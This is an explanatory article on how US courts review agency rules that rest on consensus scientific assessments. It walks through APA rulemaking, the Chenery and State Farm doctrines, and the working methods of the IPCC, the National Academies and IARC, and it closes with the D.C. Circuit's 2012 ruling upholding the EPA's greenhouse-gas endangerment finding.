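# Consensus scientific assessments as evidence for regulation: the IPCC, the National Academies, IARC and the International AI Safety Report

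## What is a rulemaking record, and what do judges check in it?

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel of experts reviews the existing research on a question and states joint conclusions. Some of the best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body; the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government; and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Artificial intelligence has had one since 2025, the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The panels read primary studies, which report original data or experiments, and judge what those studies show together. They mostly do no experiments of their own.

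When a government agency writes a rule to limit a pollutant, it will often cite a scientific panel's assessment instead of the hundreds of papers the panel reviewed. Companies that oppose the limit may then sue and argue, among other things, that the agency relied on the panel's judgment instead of its own. US courts have decided such cases about climate, air pollution and carcinogens, and their decisions are the best guide to how far a report on AI could support a rule. Understanding those decisions requires some knowledge of the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how judges review them.

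### From statute to final rule

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so every rule starts with a statute. In an invented example, Congress tells a workplace agency to set whatever limits on chemicals in factory air are "necessary to protect workers' health". A panel of toxicologists has reviewed 400 primary studies of a solvent and concluded that years of exposure above 2 parts per million probably damage the liver. The agency wants to set a limit of 1 part per million and cite the panel's review in support.

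The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page lists the usual steps for making a rule under section 553 of the 1946 statute (the APA). The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that names its legal authority and describes the proposal or the issues. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

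Courts have read a good deal into this short text. Section 553 does not expressly require agencies to publish the studies behind a proposal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national rules, imposed that requirement in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), because nobody can comment usefully on data they have not seen. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. As a result, the "concise" statement that Section 553 requires can run to hundreds of pages.

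So the solvent agency should publish the panel's report for comment, and probably the studies that matter most to its choice of limit. Suppose a manufacturer comments that the panel missed three newer studies that found healthy livers at 5 parts per million. The agency needs to explain why those studies don't change its view (perhaps they followed workers for only six months) or change the rule. Citing the panel's eminence would not answer the comment.

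The rulemaking record consists of the documents, data, comments and replies that the agency had when it issued the rule. A court reviewing the rule works from that record. It normally holds no trial and hears no new experts, so usually neither side can add a study later.

### Why later reasons do not count

Courts will not uphold a rule on arguments that agency lawyers first think of after someone sues. This limit goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other preferred shareholders could, on the ground that court decisions about trustees forbade such purchases. The Court found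 that the decisions did not forbid them. The SEC also pointed to its long experience with reorganisations, but the Court could not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not based the order on it.

The SEC reconsidered the matter and reached the same result, this time arguing from its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new decision. Justice Murphy wrote that a court must judge such a decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess at them.

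A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that judges are less strict with Congress and lower courts. They regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons. Stack argues that distrust of agency lawyers doesn't fully explain the difference. The 1943 Chenery opinion compares agencies to juries. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals judges cannot find it themselves. Similarly, when Congress has given a judgment to an agency, a court that fills in the missing reasoning has made the agency's decision for it.

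If the panel's conclusion is the only reason the solvent agency gives for its rule, the rule's survival in court depends on that conclusion. The agency's lawyers cannot build a stronger case from the 400 studies two years later.

### What makes a rule arbitrary

Under the APA, a court sets aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The modern meaning of those words comes from a case about seatbelts. In 1977 the government required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic belts, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that manufacturers would put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA decided that the rule might save few lives for its cost of roughly $1 billion, and repealed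 it.

That was not a silly line of thought. But the agency had never considered the obvious alternative, which was to require airbags, and the Supreme Court rejected the repeal. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." White then gave four grounds on which a court would normally strike down a rule. Here they are with the solvent added:

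1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. It picked 1 part per million to help the makers of a rival solvent.
2. The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The panel looked at people exposed for years, the rule also covers shipyards where nobody uses the solvent for more than a week, and the agency never mentions the difference.
3. The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. It cites the panel for proof of liver damage at 1 part per million, when the panel found such damage only above 2.
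4. The decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

A limit of 1 might still be lawful. If the statute allows a margin of safety, the agency could say that it wants one for workers who are more sensitive than average. It has to state that reason, because the record must show how it got from the panel's finding about the liver to the limit.

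White called the court's role "narrow". He wrote that judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's, and that they will forgive some lack of clarity if they can follow the agency's reasoning. Pierce (2026), however, describes the duty that *State Farm* imposes as demanding. Both descriptions seem fair, because judges leave the choice to the agency but can be very exacting about its explanation.

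*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how exacting judges can be. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered 23 states to cut nitrogen oxides, which drift across borders and help to form ozone. Its plan replaced state plans that it had rejected, but courts had temporarily blocked 12 of those rejections, so the federal plan covered far fewer states than the EPA had intended. Its cost calculations might not have held for the remaining states. According to *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, the majority read some of the comments as raising this problem and found that the EPA had not dealt with it. The majority wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in JD Supra).

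In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Justice Barrett dissented, joined by three other justices. She argued that no commenter had made the objection with the "reasonable specificity" that the Clean Air Act requires; the closest was one vague sentence about new modelling. She also thought the EPA had a good answer to the objection, because it had set its emission limits from nationwide data on each industry, so the number of states probably made no difference. But the EPA spelled this out only in April 2024, about ten months after the rule, and *Chenery* makes it hard for an agency to rely on such a late explanation. Barrett also noted that the majority never found the plan itself unreasonable.

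The vote in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* was 5–4, and the decision was only a stay, a temporary block while the lawsuit went on, according to SCOTUSblog. It is therefore weaker authority than a final ruling. Still, a writer at the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, who found the dissent more convincing, thought the decision could affect how courts review rules in future. A careful agency would now answer even a half-formed objection to a panel's report.

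### Substantial evidence

Under some statutes, judges instead check whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. That means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, but the agency does not have to show that its conclusion is the most likely one. The APA applies this test to formal proceedings, which resemble trials, and Congress has also applied it to some ordinary rules.

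In practice the two tests usually give the same result. Courts reviewed versions of one car safety standard under both tests. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the requirement for automatic protection as resting on substantial evidence. In 1979 another upheld a later version as rational and non-arbitrary. *State Farm* applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test, while noting that Congress had wanted substantial evidence behind findings under the same statute. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, went further in a 1984 banking case, *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors*, and treated the two as the same test on questions of factual support.

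Not every court agrees. When the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), it described substantial evidence as the more rigorous test. So the name of the test can matter in close cases, and it may matter more in some courts than in others.

### Deference on law and deference on science

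US judges used to defer to agencies on both the meaning of statutes and the state of the science, but they recently stopped deferring on the meaning of statutes.

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept any permissible reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reading informative, especially where it draws on facts within the agency's expertise. In the solvent case, the judge decides whether "health" includes a passing headache.

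Whether the solvent damages livers is a question of fact, and Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Loper Bright* that the APA calls for deferential review of an agency's factfinding and policymaking. Congress may also give an agency some discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must decide whether the agency had legal authority before it asks whether the rule is arbitrary.

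In the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court gave the classic statement of deference to agencies on scientific questions. Justice O'Connor (1983) wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. It admitted that this was uncertain, because water might get in after an earthquake fault shifted, a meteor struck or people dug into the site, and the evidence that a good site existed was "tentative but favorable". The Court upheld the assumption 8–0.

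Agencies like to quote that line by itself, but O'Connor also relied on the assumption's limited purpose and on the fact that the Commission had overestimated other releases in the same table as a precaution. Most importantly, the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why it thought they would not change any licensing decision. The case therefore gives much less support to an agency that hides its uncertainties.

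Courts still defer to agencies on science after the end of *Chevron*, and the D.C. Circuit did so again this June in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). But the boundary between law and science is not always clear. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) points out that judges use "expertise" for an agency's knowledge of its statute, its policy judgment and its scientific competence, often without separating them. If a statute lets an agency act only on a "significant risk", a judge decides what the phrase means and the agency estimates the risk. A litigant who wants less deference will therefore present as much of the dispute as possible as a question about what the phrase means.

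### Whose decision is it?

No agency can rerun 400 studies of a solvent, let alone the thousands behind a climate report, and the D.C. Circuit did not require the EPA to do so in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Yet judicial review is based on the assumption that the agency made the decision. Congress gave the agency the power to decide, and judges defer to it on science because they expect it to know more than they do. When the knowledge comes from an outside panel, it is unclear what a judge is deferring to.

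If the solvent agency checked how the panel chose and weighed its studies, answered the manufacturer, and explained why a finding about 2 parts per million justifies a limit of 1, it probably made its own decision, even though it ran no experiments. It is much harder to say so if the agency only pasted in the panel's summary. Many rules will fall between these cases, and a judge has only the record to work out how much of the thinking the agency did.

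## How do the IPCC, the National Academies and IARC reach and word their conclusions?

An agency that relies on a panel's report can put the panel's working methods into its record, so that a judge can see how the panel reached its conclusions. The EPA did this in 2009, when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Its replies to comments came with an appendix titled *IPCC Principles and Procedures* and another that reprinted the National Academies' account of how their studies work. The IPCC, the National Academies and IARC all aim for consensus, but their procedures are quite different. For example, governments negotiate part of the IPCC's text line by line but have no say in IARC's.

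### Who writes and checks an IPCC report

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide which reports to produce, agree on the outlines, and elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to lead the work for a cycle of about seven years. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways to limit it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau members in charge of each working group choose among the nominees. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for two IPCC workshops, reports that nominations typically outnumber places by five or six to one. The current assessment, the seventh, has 664 authors and review editors.

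When choosing authors, the IPCC's working groups have to aim for a range of scientific views and regions. The rules are vague about who makes the final choice. The IPCC (2026) listed this among the points that need attention in a paper on those rules, along with the definition of a conflict of interest.

The IPCC's sixth assessment cited about 60,000 references. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutes if they check the quality themselves, but they may not use blogs or social media, or generally newspapers. The IPCC revised its procedures after critics found errors in its fourth assessment (2007). The most embarrassing was a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which came from a conservation group's report.

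Outside experts comment on the first full draft, and then experts and governments both comment on the second. For the sixth assessment's volume on limiting climate change, the two rounds brought in about 22,000 and 32,000 comments. Authors must answer every one, either accepting it or giving a reason for refusing, and review editors check that they have dealt with the substantive ones. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies afterwards. On paper, the duty to answer every comment goes further than what US courts ask of agencies. (With 54,000 comments, some of the answers are probably perfunctory.)

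### What governments approve

Each volume of the sixth assessment was 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, far too much to negotiate. Governments therefore accept the chapters as a whole, which means they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced. They approve only the summary for policymakers line by line, and are supposed to consult the chapters' leading authors to make sure it matches the full report. Sometimes the authors then adjust a chapter to fit the approved summary, which IPCC insiders call "trickle-back". Apart from minor editing, the procedures allow such changes only to ensure consistency, and the authors must list them in writing.

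Critics think this process leaves room for politics. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in a book on the IPCC, describes how governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. The authors' check makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement, but a government may still manage to keep a true one out. This bias is fairly convenient for a regulator, because a sentence that both Saudi Arabia and the Pacific island states let through is difficult to call alarmist. An omission from the summary proves much less, so a careful agency would look in the chapters.

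Under the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013), governments must do their best to reach consensus. If they fail, the report has to explain the differing views, and a government can ask the IPCC to put its view on record. Skea and colleagues write that governments have almost always agreed. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Disagreement therefore usually appears in the text as a range or a competing explanation, and rarely as a signed minority opinion. The reports must also stay neutral on policy, so they can assess what a carbon tax would do but don't recommend one.

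In 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors, but it covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New research has to wait for the next assessment, and governments control when that appears. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some want all three volumes in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the volumes on impacts and on limiting climate change to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that supporters of a slower pace say rushing to meet the UN's date would politicise the science. Under the four options being considered at the time, the last volume would appear between September 2028 and July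 2029.

On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). An agency that writes a climate rule in 2027 will therefore have to use IPCC volumes from 2021 and 2022 and find the newer studies itself.

### What "very likely" and "high confidence" mean

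IPCC authors use calibrated language, which means that certain words have fixed meanings on a published scale. For likelihood, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set these values:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
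| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%) and "more likely than not" (above 50%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely", and "likely" does not mean "between 66 and 90%". The numbers may come from statistics, models or the authors' own judgment.

Confidence is a judgment about whether a finding is valid, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Suppose dozens of good studies of the solvent from the last section, some on workers and some on rats, nearly all find liver damage. The evidence is robust and the agreement high, so the authors would have high or very high confidence.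 If there are only two small studies and both find damage, the agreement is high but the evidence is limited. The authors might then choose medium confidence or report only the two ratings.

Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for turning ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence. The same ratings can support different levels, as long as more evidence and more agreement go with more confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they say IPCC authors should report those ratings without assigning a confidence level.

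"High confidence" does not correspond to any percentage, but authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. They may then leave out the confidence level, so "very likely" on its own usually implies high confidence. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can drop the qualifiers. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

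Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group of experts can become overconfident through discussion. They suggest, but don't require, that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. They do tell authors to provide a "traceable account" in the chapter of how the team weighed the evidence for every key finding. This is probably the most useful safeguard for an agency, which can follow the account back to the primary studies and check whether they apply to its own problem.

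The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and saying where the probabilities came from. The IPCC's *Annex A* to the guidance sets out how the new rules respond to these recommendations. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complains that readers now have to keep track of separate scales for evidence, agreement and confidence, as well as likelihood. The complaint is reasonable, because a judge who sees "likely" in one sentence and "medium confidence" in the next could easily take them for two points on a single scale.

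### The National Academies: a committee for each question

The National Academies have no assessment cycle and no member governments. Work usually begins when a sponsor, often a federal agency, wants a question answered and pays for a study. The sponsor works with the Academies' staff and board members on a "statement of task", which lists the questions and limits the scope. According to the Academies, an executive committee of their governing board must approve the statement, work plan and budget.

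The statement of task matters a good deal to an agency that later cites the report. If the task covers only solvent exposure in factories, the committee shouldn't offer conclusions about shipyards, because reviewers check that the report stays within the task. A sponsor might also frame the question to favor its own view, and the approval step is the main protection against that.

The Academies then choose a committee of volunteers. Since 1997 federal law has required them to seek a balance of viewpoints and to avoid members with direct conflicts of interest, unless a person's expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere. Critics mainly object that the Academies apply these rules too loosely. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, looked for financial ties to relevant companies within the previous five years and reported serious breaches of both requirements.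 The Academies answered that CSPI's definition of a conflict would exclude people with no financial stake in the outcome.

In 2017 the Academies began printing conflict disclosures in their reports instead of only posting them online, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Criticism continued. The Project On Government Oversight, or POGO (2021), a watchdog group, examined a 14-member committee that reported on alleged overcharging by drug makers. Two members had disclosed conflicts, and POGO counted seven more with undisclosed ties. A tie does not show that a conclusion is wrong, but an opponent in court will bring it up, so an agency would do well to check for ties before citing a report.

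A National Academies committee can invite speakers and take written input from the public, but it deliberates in private. Outside experts, whose identities are hidden from the committee, then review its draft and ask, among other things, whether the evidence in the report supports each conclusion. Volunteers called monitors decide whether the committee has responded adequately, and the sponsor can see the report only after the Academies' review office signs off. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* describes these steps and adds that drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication. This confidentiality probably makes reviewers franker. It also means that an agency can tell a court that outside experts reviewed the report but can't show what they objected to, which it could do for an IPCC report.

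National Academies committees try for consensus, but a member who still disagrees may add a dissenting statement, though this is uncommon. In a 1980 report on low-level radiation, for example, the committee's chairman dissented because he thought its estimates of cancer risk were too low, and another member because he thought they were too high. The committees have no shared scale for expressing certainty like the IPCC's, although some devise their own, so the strength of a conclusion often depends on the ordinary meaning of its words.

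Unlike the IPCC, the Academies often recommend what to do. An agency can use a recommendation to support a policy, but recommendations involve more than science, and the agency still needs its own reasons for following one. The Academies also don't revise old reports when the science changes. They leave them online and may study the topic again, possibly years later.

### IARC: hazards, without the size of the risk

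IARC deals with the narrower question of whether something can cause cancer in people. It defines a hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC's Preamble (2019), the rulebook for its Monographs, calls this distinction "fundamental" and limits the Monographs to hazards.

About every five years, an advisory group recommends agents to review, such as chemicals, viruses or kinds of work, and IARC picks from the list. It then selects a working group for each volume. Members have usually published on the agents or on related methods, and they must have no conflict of interest. An expert with a conflict can attend as an "invited specialist", but may not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. IARC publishes the names and a summary of declared interests about two months before the meeting,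 so that outsiders can point out anything missing.

The members of an IARC working group prepare drafts and then meet for about eight days, first in subgroups and then together. They review studies of cancer in humans and in animals, along with mechanistic evidence of how the agent acts in the body, such as whether it damages DNA. The evidence must be publicly available. Consensus means broad agreement and does not require unanimity. If consensus isn't apparent, the chair may poll the members. A volume can mention a minority view. In 2011, when IARC classified mobile-phone radiation as possibly carcinogenic, a few members thought the human evidence was too poor to support even that classification.

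The overall evaluation puts the agent in one of four groups:

- Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", is mainly for agents with sufficient evidence in humans.
- Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", usually requires two weaker supports, such as limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals.
- Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", usually requires one of them.
- Group 3, "not classifiable", takes the rest.

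"Probably" here is not the IPCC's "likely". IARC attaches no percentage to it.

Neither governments nor outside reviewers approve IARC's conclusions. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical makers, objects that IARC insists on peer-reviewed studies, with some exceptions, but won't submit its own conclusions to independent peer review. The council has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is reasonable. IARC describes peer review as one purpose of the meeting, and members review one another's drafts, but the same people also reach the conclusion. IARC also keeps the drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot see how the text changed.

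### How glyphosate reached Group 2A

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup. Seventeen experts from 11 countries met at IARC from 3 to 10 March 2015 to evaluate it and four other pesticides. They began by rating each kind of evidence.

The human evidence was "limited", which IARC uses to mean that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or some other exposure could also explain the results. Some studies had found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, among people exposed to glyphosate. But the Agricultural Health Study, which followed thousands of US farmers, found no link, as Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* reported. The animal evidence was "sufficient", because pure glyphosate had produced tumours in mice and rats. The evidence that glyphosate can damage genetic material was "strong".

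The group then combined the ratings. Limited human evidence plus sufficient animal evidence leads to Group 2A, and the mechanistic evidence gave further support. Among the other pesticides, diazinon had only limited evidence in both humans and animals, but the group also placed it in 2A because the mechanistic evidence was strong. It placed parathion in 2B, as the human evidence was inadequate.

The working group did not estimate how many people would get cancer from spraying a field with glyphosate or from eating bread with traces of it. The size of the effect does not directly determine IARC's classification. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for both is convincing, although smoking causes far more cancer. A very dangerous chemical could be in Group 3 because hardly anyone has studied it.

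People often mistake IARC's groups for levels of risk. Medical Xpress' *Popular weed killer deemed probable* (2015) described them as "levels of risks" and placed glyphosate in the same category of risk as anabolic steroids and shift work. IARC is partly to blame, because its series had "Carcinogenic Risks" in the title until 2019. Those words appear at the front of the glyphosate volume, IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017).

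The EPA has concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in humans. The EPA and IARC disagreed about the hazard itself, so the common explanation for their conflict, that IARC looked at hazard and the EPA at risk, is only partly right. The EPA also considered companies' unpublished tests, which IARC's rules exclude. The dispute went to court, where one question was whether California could require cancer warnings based on IARC's classification.

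If IARC placed the solvent in Group 1, the agency would have good support for saying that the solvent can cause cancer. The classification would not support a limit of 1 part per million over a limit of 5, and IARC would not advise on whether to have a limit at all. The agency would need a separate estimate of the risk at each level.

| | IPCC | National Academies | IARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Summary line by line; chapters as a whole | None | None |
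| Graded wording | Likelihood and confidence scales | No shared scale | Four groups for strength of evidence |
| Dissent | Differing views in the text; governments' views on request | Separate statement possible | Chair may poll; volume may mention a minority view |
| Policy advice | Assesses options, recommends none | Often recommends | None |
| Update cycle | About seven years | None; new study if commissioned | No fixed cycle for an agent; new priorities about every five years |

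## Why did a court let the EPA rest its climate finding on the IPCC?

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to regulate any pollutant from new cars that "in his judgment" contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". After the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as pollutants, the EPA had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare. In 2009 it found that they do. It took most of the science from the IPCC and two American bodies. The states and companies that sued argued that the Administrator had therefore never made the required judgment.

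Three judges of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument without dissent in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A* (2012), an unsigned opinion. The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, describes the basis for the repeal as a new reading of the statute. The 2012 opinion is still probably the most important US decision on whether an agency can base a rule on a scientific panel's assessment.

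### How the EPA made the finding

The EPA published its *Proposed Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009) in the Federal Register on 24 April. Comments closed two months later, and the Administrator, Lisa Jackson, signed the final version, *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases Under Section 202(a)* (2009), on 7 December. It treats six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, as a single pollutant.

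Under the statute, the EPA had to decide only whether the pollution endangers health or welfare and whether new vehicles contribute to it. The finding itself imposed no requirements, but the EPA needed it to limit emissions from cars, which it did in 2010. Under the EPA's long-standing reading of the Act, the car limits then triggered permit requirements for factories and power plants. Coal companies, cattle farmers and home builders therefore joined the lawsuit over car emissions, in which eighty parties had to share one industry brief.

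For the science, the EPA turned to "major assessments" by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program (which coordinates federal climate research) and the National Research Council, then the National Academies' operating arm. These reports drew together thousands of studies. The EPA took from them:

- how much greenhouse gas people emit and how much builds up in the air,
- how temperature and climate have changed as a result, and how much of the change is due to people,
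- how the climate will probably change in future,
- what that will do to health, society and the environment.

The EPA's scientific case rested almost entirely on the assessments. The agency wrote that it had placed "primary and significant weight" on them, and it declined to carry out a new assessment of the underlying studies.

The three sources also overlapped. The EPA acknowledged that the US programme had adopted several of the IPCC's key findings, including that human emissions explain the observed warming. The EPA therefore had fewer than three independent opinions on the main question.

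### Three lines of evidence

The finding depended on the claim that the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity was "very likely" the root cause of recent warming. The EPA's technical document used "very likely" as the IPCC's 2007 report did, to mean a probability of 90–99%. According to the D.C. Circuit, the EPA had three lines of evidence for this claim.

One was the basic physics of the climate. Over the previous half-century, the sun and volcanoes would probably have cooled the planet if nothing else had changed, yet it warmed. The pattern of warming also fits greenhouse gases, because the lowest layer of the atmosphere had warmed while the layer just above it had cooled. (A hotter sun should warm both.)

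The EPA also used estimates of past temperatures. It had high confidence that the global average temperature was higher in the last few decades than in any comparable period in the previous four centuries. Evidence for earlier times was weaker. Many places seemed to have been warmer in the last 25 years than in any period of that length since the year 900, but the studies reported significant uncertainty about this.

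The remaining evidence came from computer models built on physical principles. These models reproduced the recent warming only when scientists included human emissions.

The EPA still had to show that warming is dangerous and that cars contribute to it. It found that health was likely to suffer from higher temperatures, more extreme weather, worse air quality, and more germs in food and water. For welfare, it cited risks to farming, forests, energy supply, water, coasts and wildlife.

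The industry brief, the Coalition for Responsible Regulation's *Joint Opening Brief of Non-State Petitioners and Supporting Intervenors* (2011), attacked all three lines of evidence, often by quoting the IPCC. The IPCC had rated scientific understanding of the sun's overall effect on climate as "low", and the brief cited similar admissions about clouds. It questioned how the EPA could be at least 90% sure of the cause of warming when the IPCC was so unsure about the sun.

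Scientists can be unsure how much the sun's output has varied and still be confident that it varied too little to explain the warming. Whether the evidence justified that confidence is a question for climate scientists, and the judges did not go through the physics. They treated the objection about the sun as a complaint that the record contained too much uncertainty, and replied that some uncertainty is not enough to overturn an endangerment finding.

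### The charge of delegation

The states based their delegation argument on a D.C. Circuit decision, *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks competitors could lease. The FCC let state utility commissions make some of these decisions, market by market. The court struck this down as subdelegation, which means that an agency lets an outside body make a decision Congress assigned to the agency. An agency can normally pass decisions down to its own staff, but it needs Congress's permission to pass them to outsiders.

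In their brief, Texas and Virginia (2011) quoted two reasons for that rule: "lines of accountability may blur" when outsiders decide, and the outsiders may have goals that conflict with the statute. The states thought the IPCC was a good example of both dangers. They called it a foreign body that did not follow American scientific and legal standards. They also complained that the rulemaking record lacked the data underlying the assessments, although the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to include all the data on which a proposed rule relies.

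The industry brief argued that the Administrator had made "no independent judgment" and had summarised what others had written because she was in a hurry to issue the car standards. It added that the EPA deserved no deference, since the expertise it relied on was not its own.

The comparison with the telephone case is weak in one respect. The state commissions made decisions that legally bound telephone companies, whereas the IPCC made no decision about American cars and had no reason to consider what "endanger" means in the Clean Air Act. But *U.S. Telecom* also covers a less obvious kind of delegation, in which an agency merely rubber-stamps what outsiders give it. The court accepted that agencies may ask outsiders for facts and advice, as long as they make the final decision themselves. The remaining question is whether the Administrator did more than sign the finding.

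### The court's two answers

The court called the delegation argument "little more than a semantic trick". It answered first that a synthesis of other people's studies is ordinary scientific evidence, since even a single research paper usually summarises earlier work and builds on it. The EPA had looked for the existing evidence and reviewed it, as any decision-maker does with a scientific question. The judges wrote that the agency "is not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it takes up such a question.

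That is surely right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A paper on tree rings summarises earlier work to support a finding about tree rings. An IPCC chapter weighs all the evidence on whether people caused the warming and reaches a conclusion, which is much closer to the job Congress gave the Administrator. If calling a document "evidence" were enough, an agency could adopt any panel's conclusion without reading the report.

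The second answer deals with this. The court found that the EPA had used the assessments as evidence for its own judgment and not as substitutes for it. It pointed to several things the EPA had done:

1. The EPA evaluated the procedures by which the panels had produced their reports. (It had compared the IPCC's procedures with its own standards for the quality of information.)
2. It reviewed what the reports contained.
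3. It considered how deep a scientific consensus they represented, and on the strength of all this decided that they were the best source material available.
4. It then reviewed the reports together with the public's comments on the science, and decided whether the evidence justified a finding of endangerment.

This work doesn't require a laboratory. An agency with a few competent scientists can do it in months of reading and writing, a modest effort for the use of thousands of studies. The agency must document the work, however. The judges relied on what "appears from the record", and under *Chenery* the EPA's lawyers could not have filled a gap later.

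The court did not say how critically an agency must read the assessments. Its opinion gives no example of the EPA rejecting or softening a panel's conclusion. An agency that reads a report closely and agrees with all of it will produce much the same rule as one that skims the summary, and a judge can tell them apart only by the quality of their explanations and replies to comments. The EPA's replies filled many volumes. With a less extensive record, the EPA would have found it much harder to answer the charge that it had rubber-stamped the panels' conclusions.

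The court's two paragraphs on delegation also don't discuss the complaint about missing data. The EPA could reply that it relied on the assessments, which anyone could read, and not directly on the data behind them. That is reasonable, but it fits a little awkwardly with the rule in *Portland Cement* that people must be able to see the studies behind a proposal. A challenger who could not get a particular dataset needed to test a particular IPCC conclusion would have a stronger complaint than the one Texas and Virginia made.

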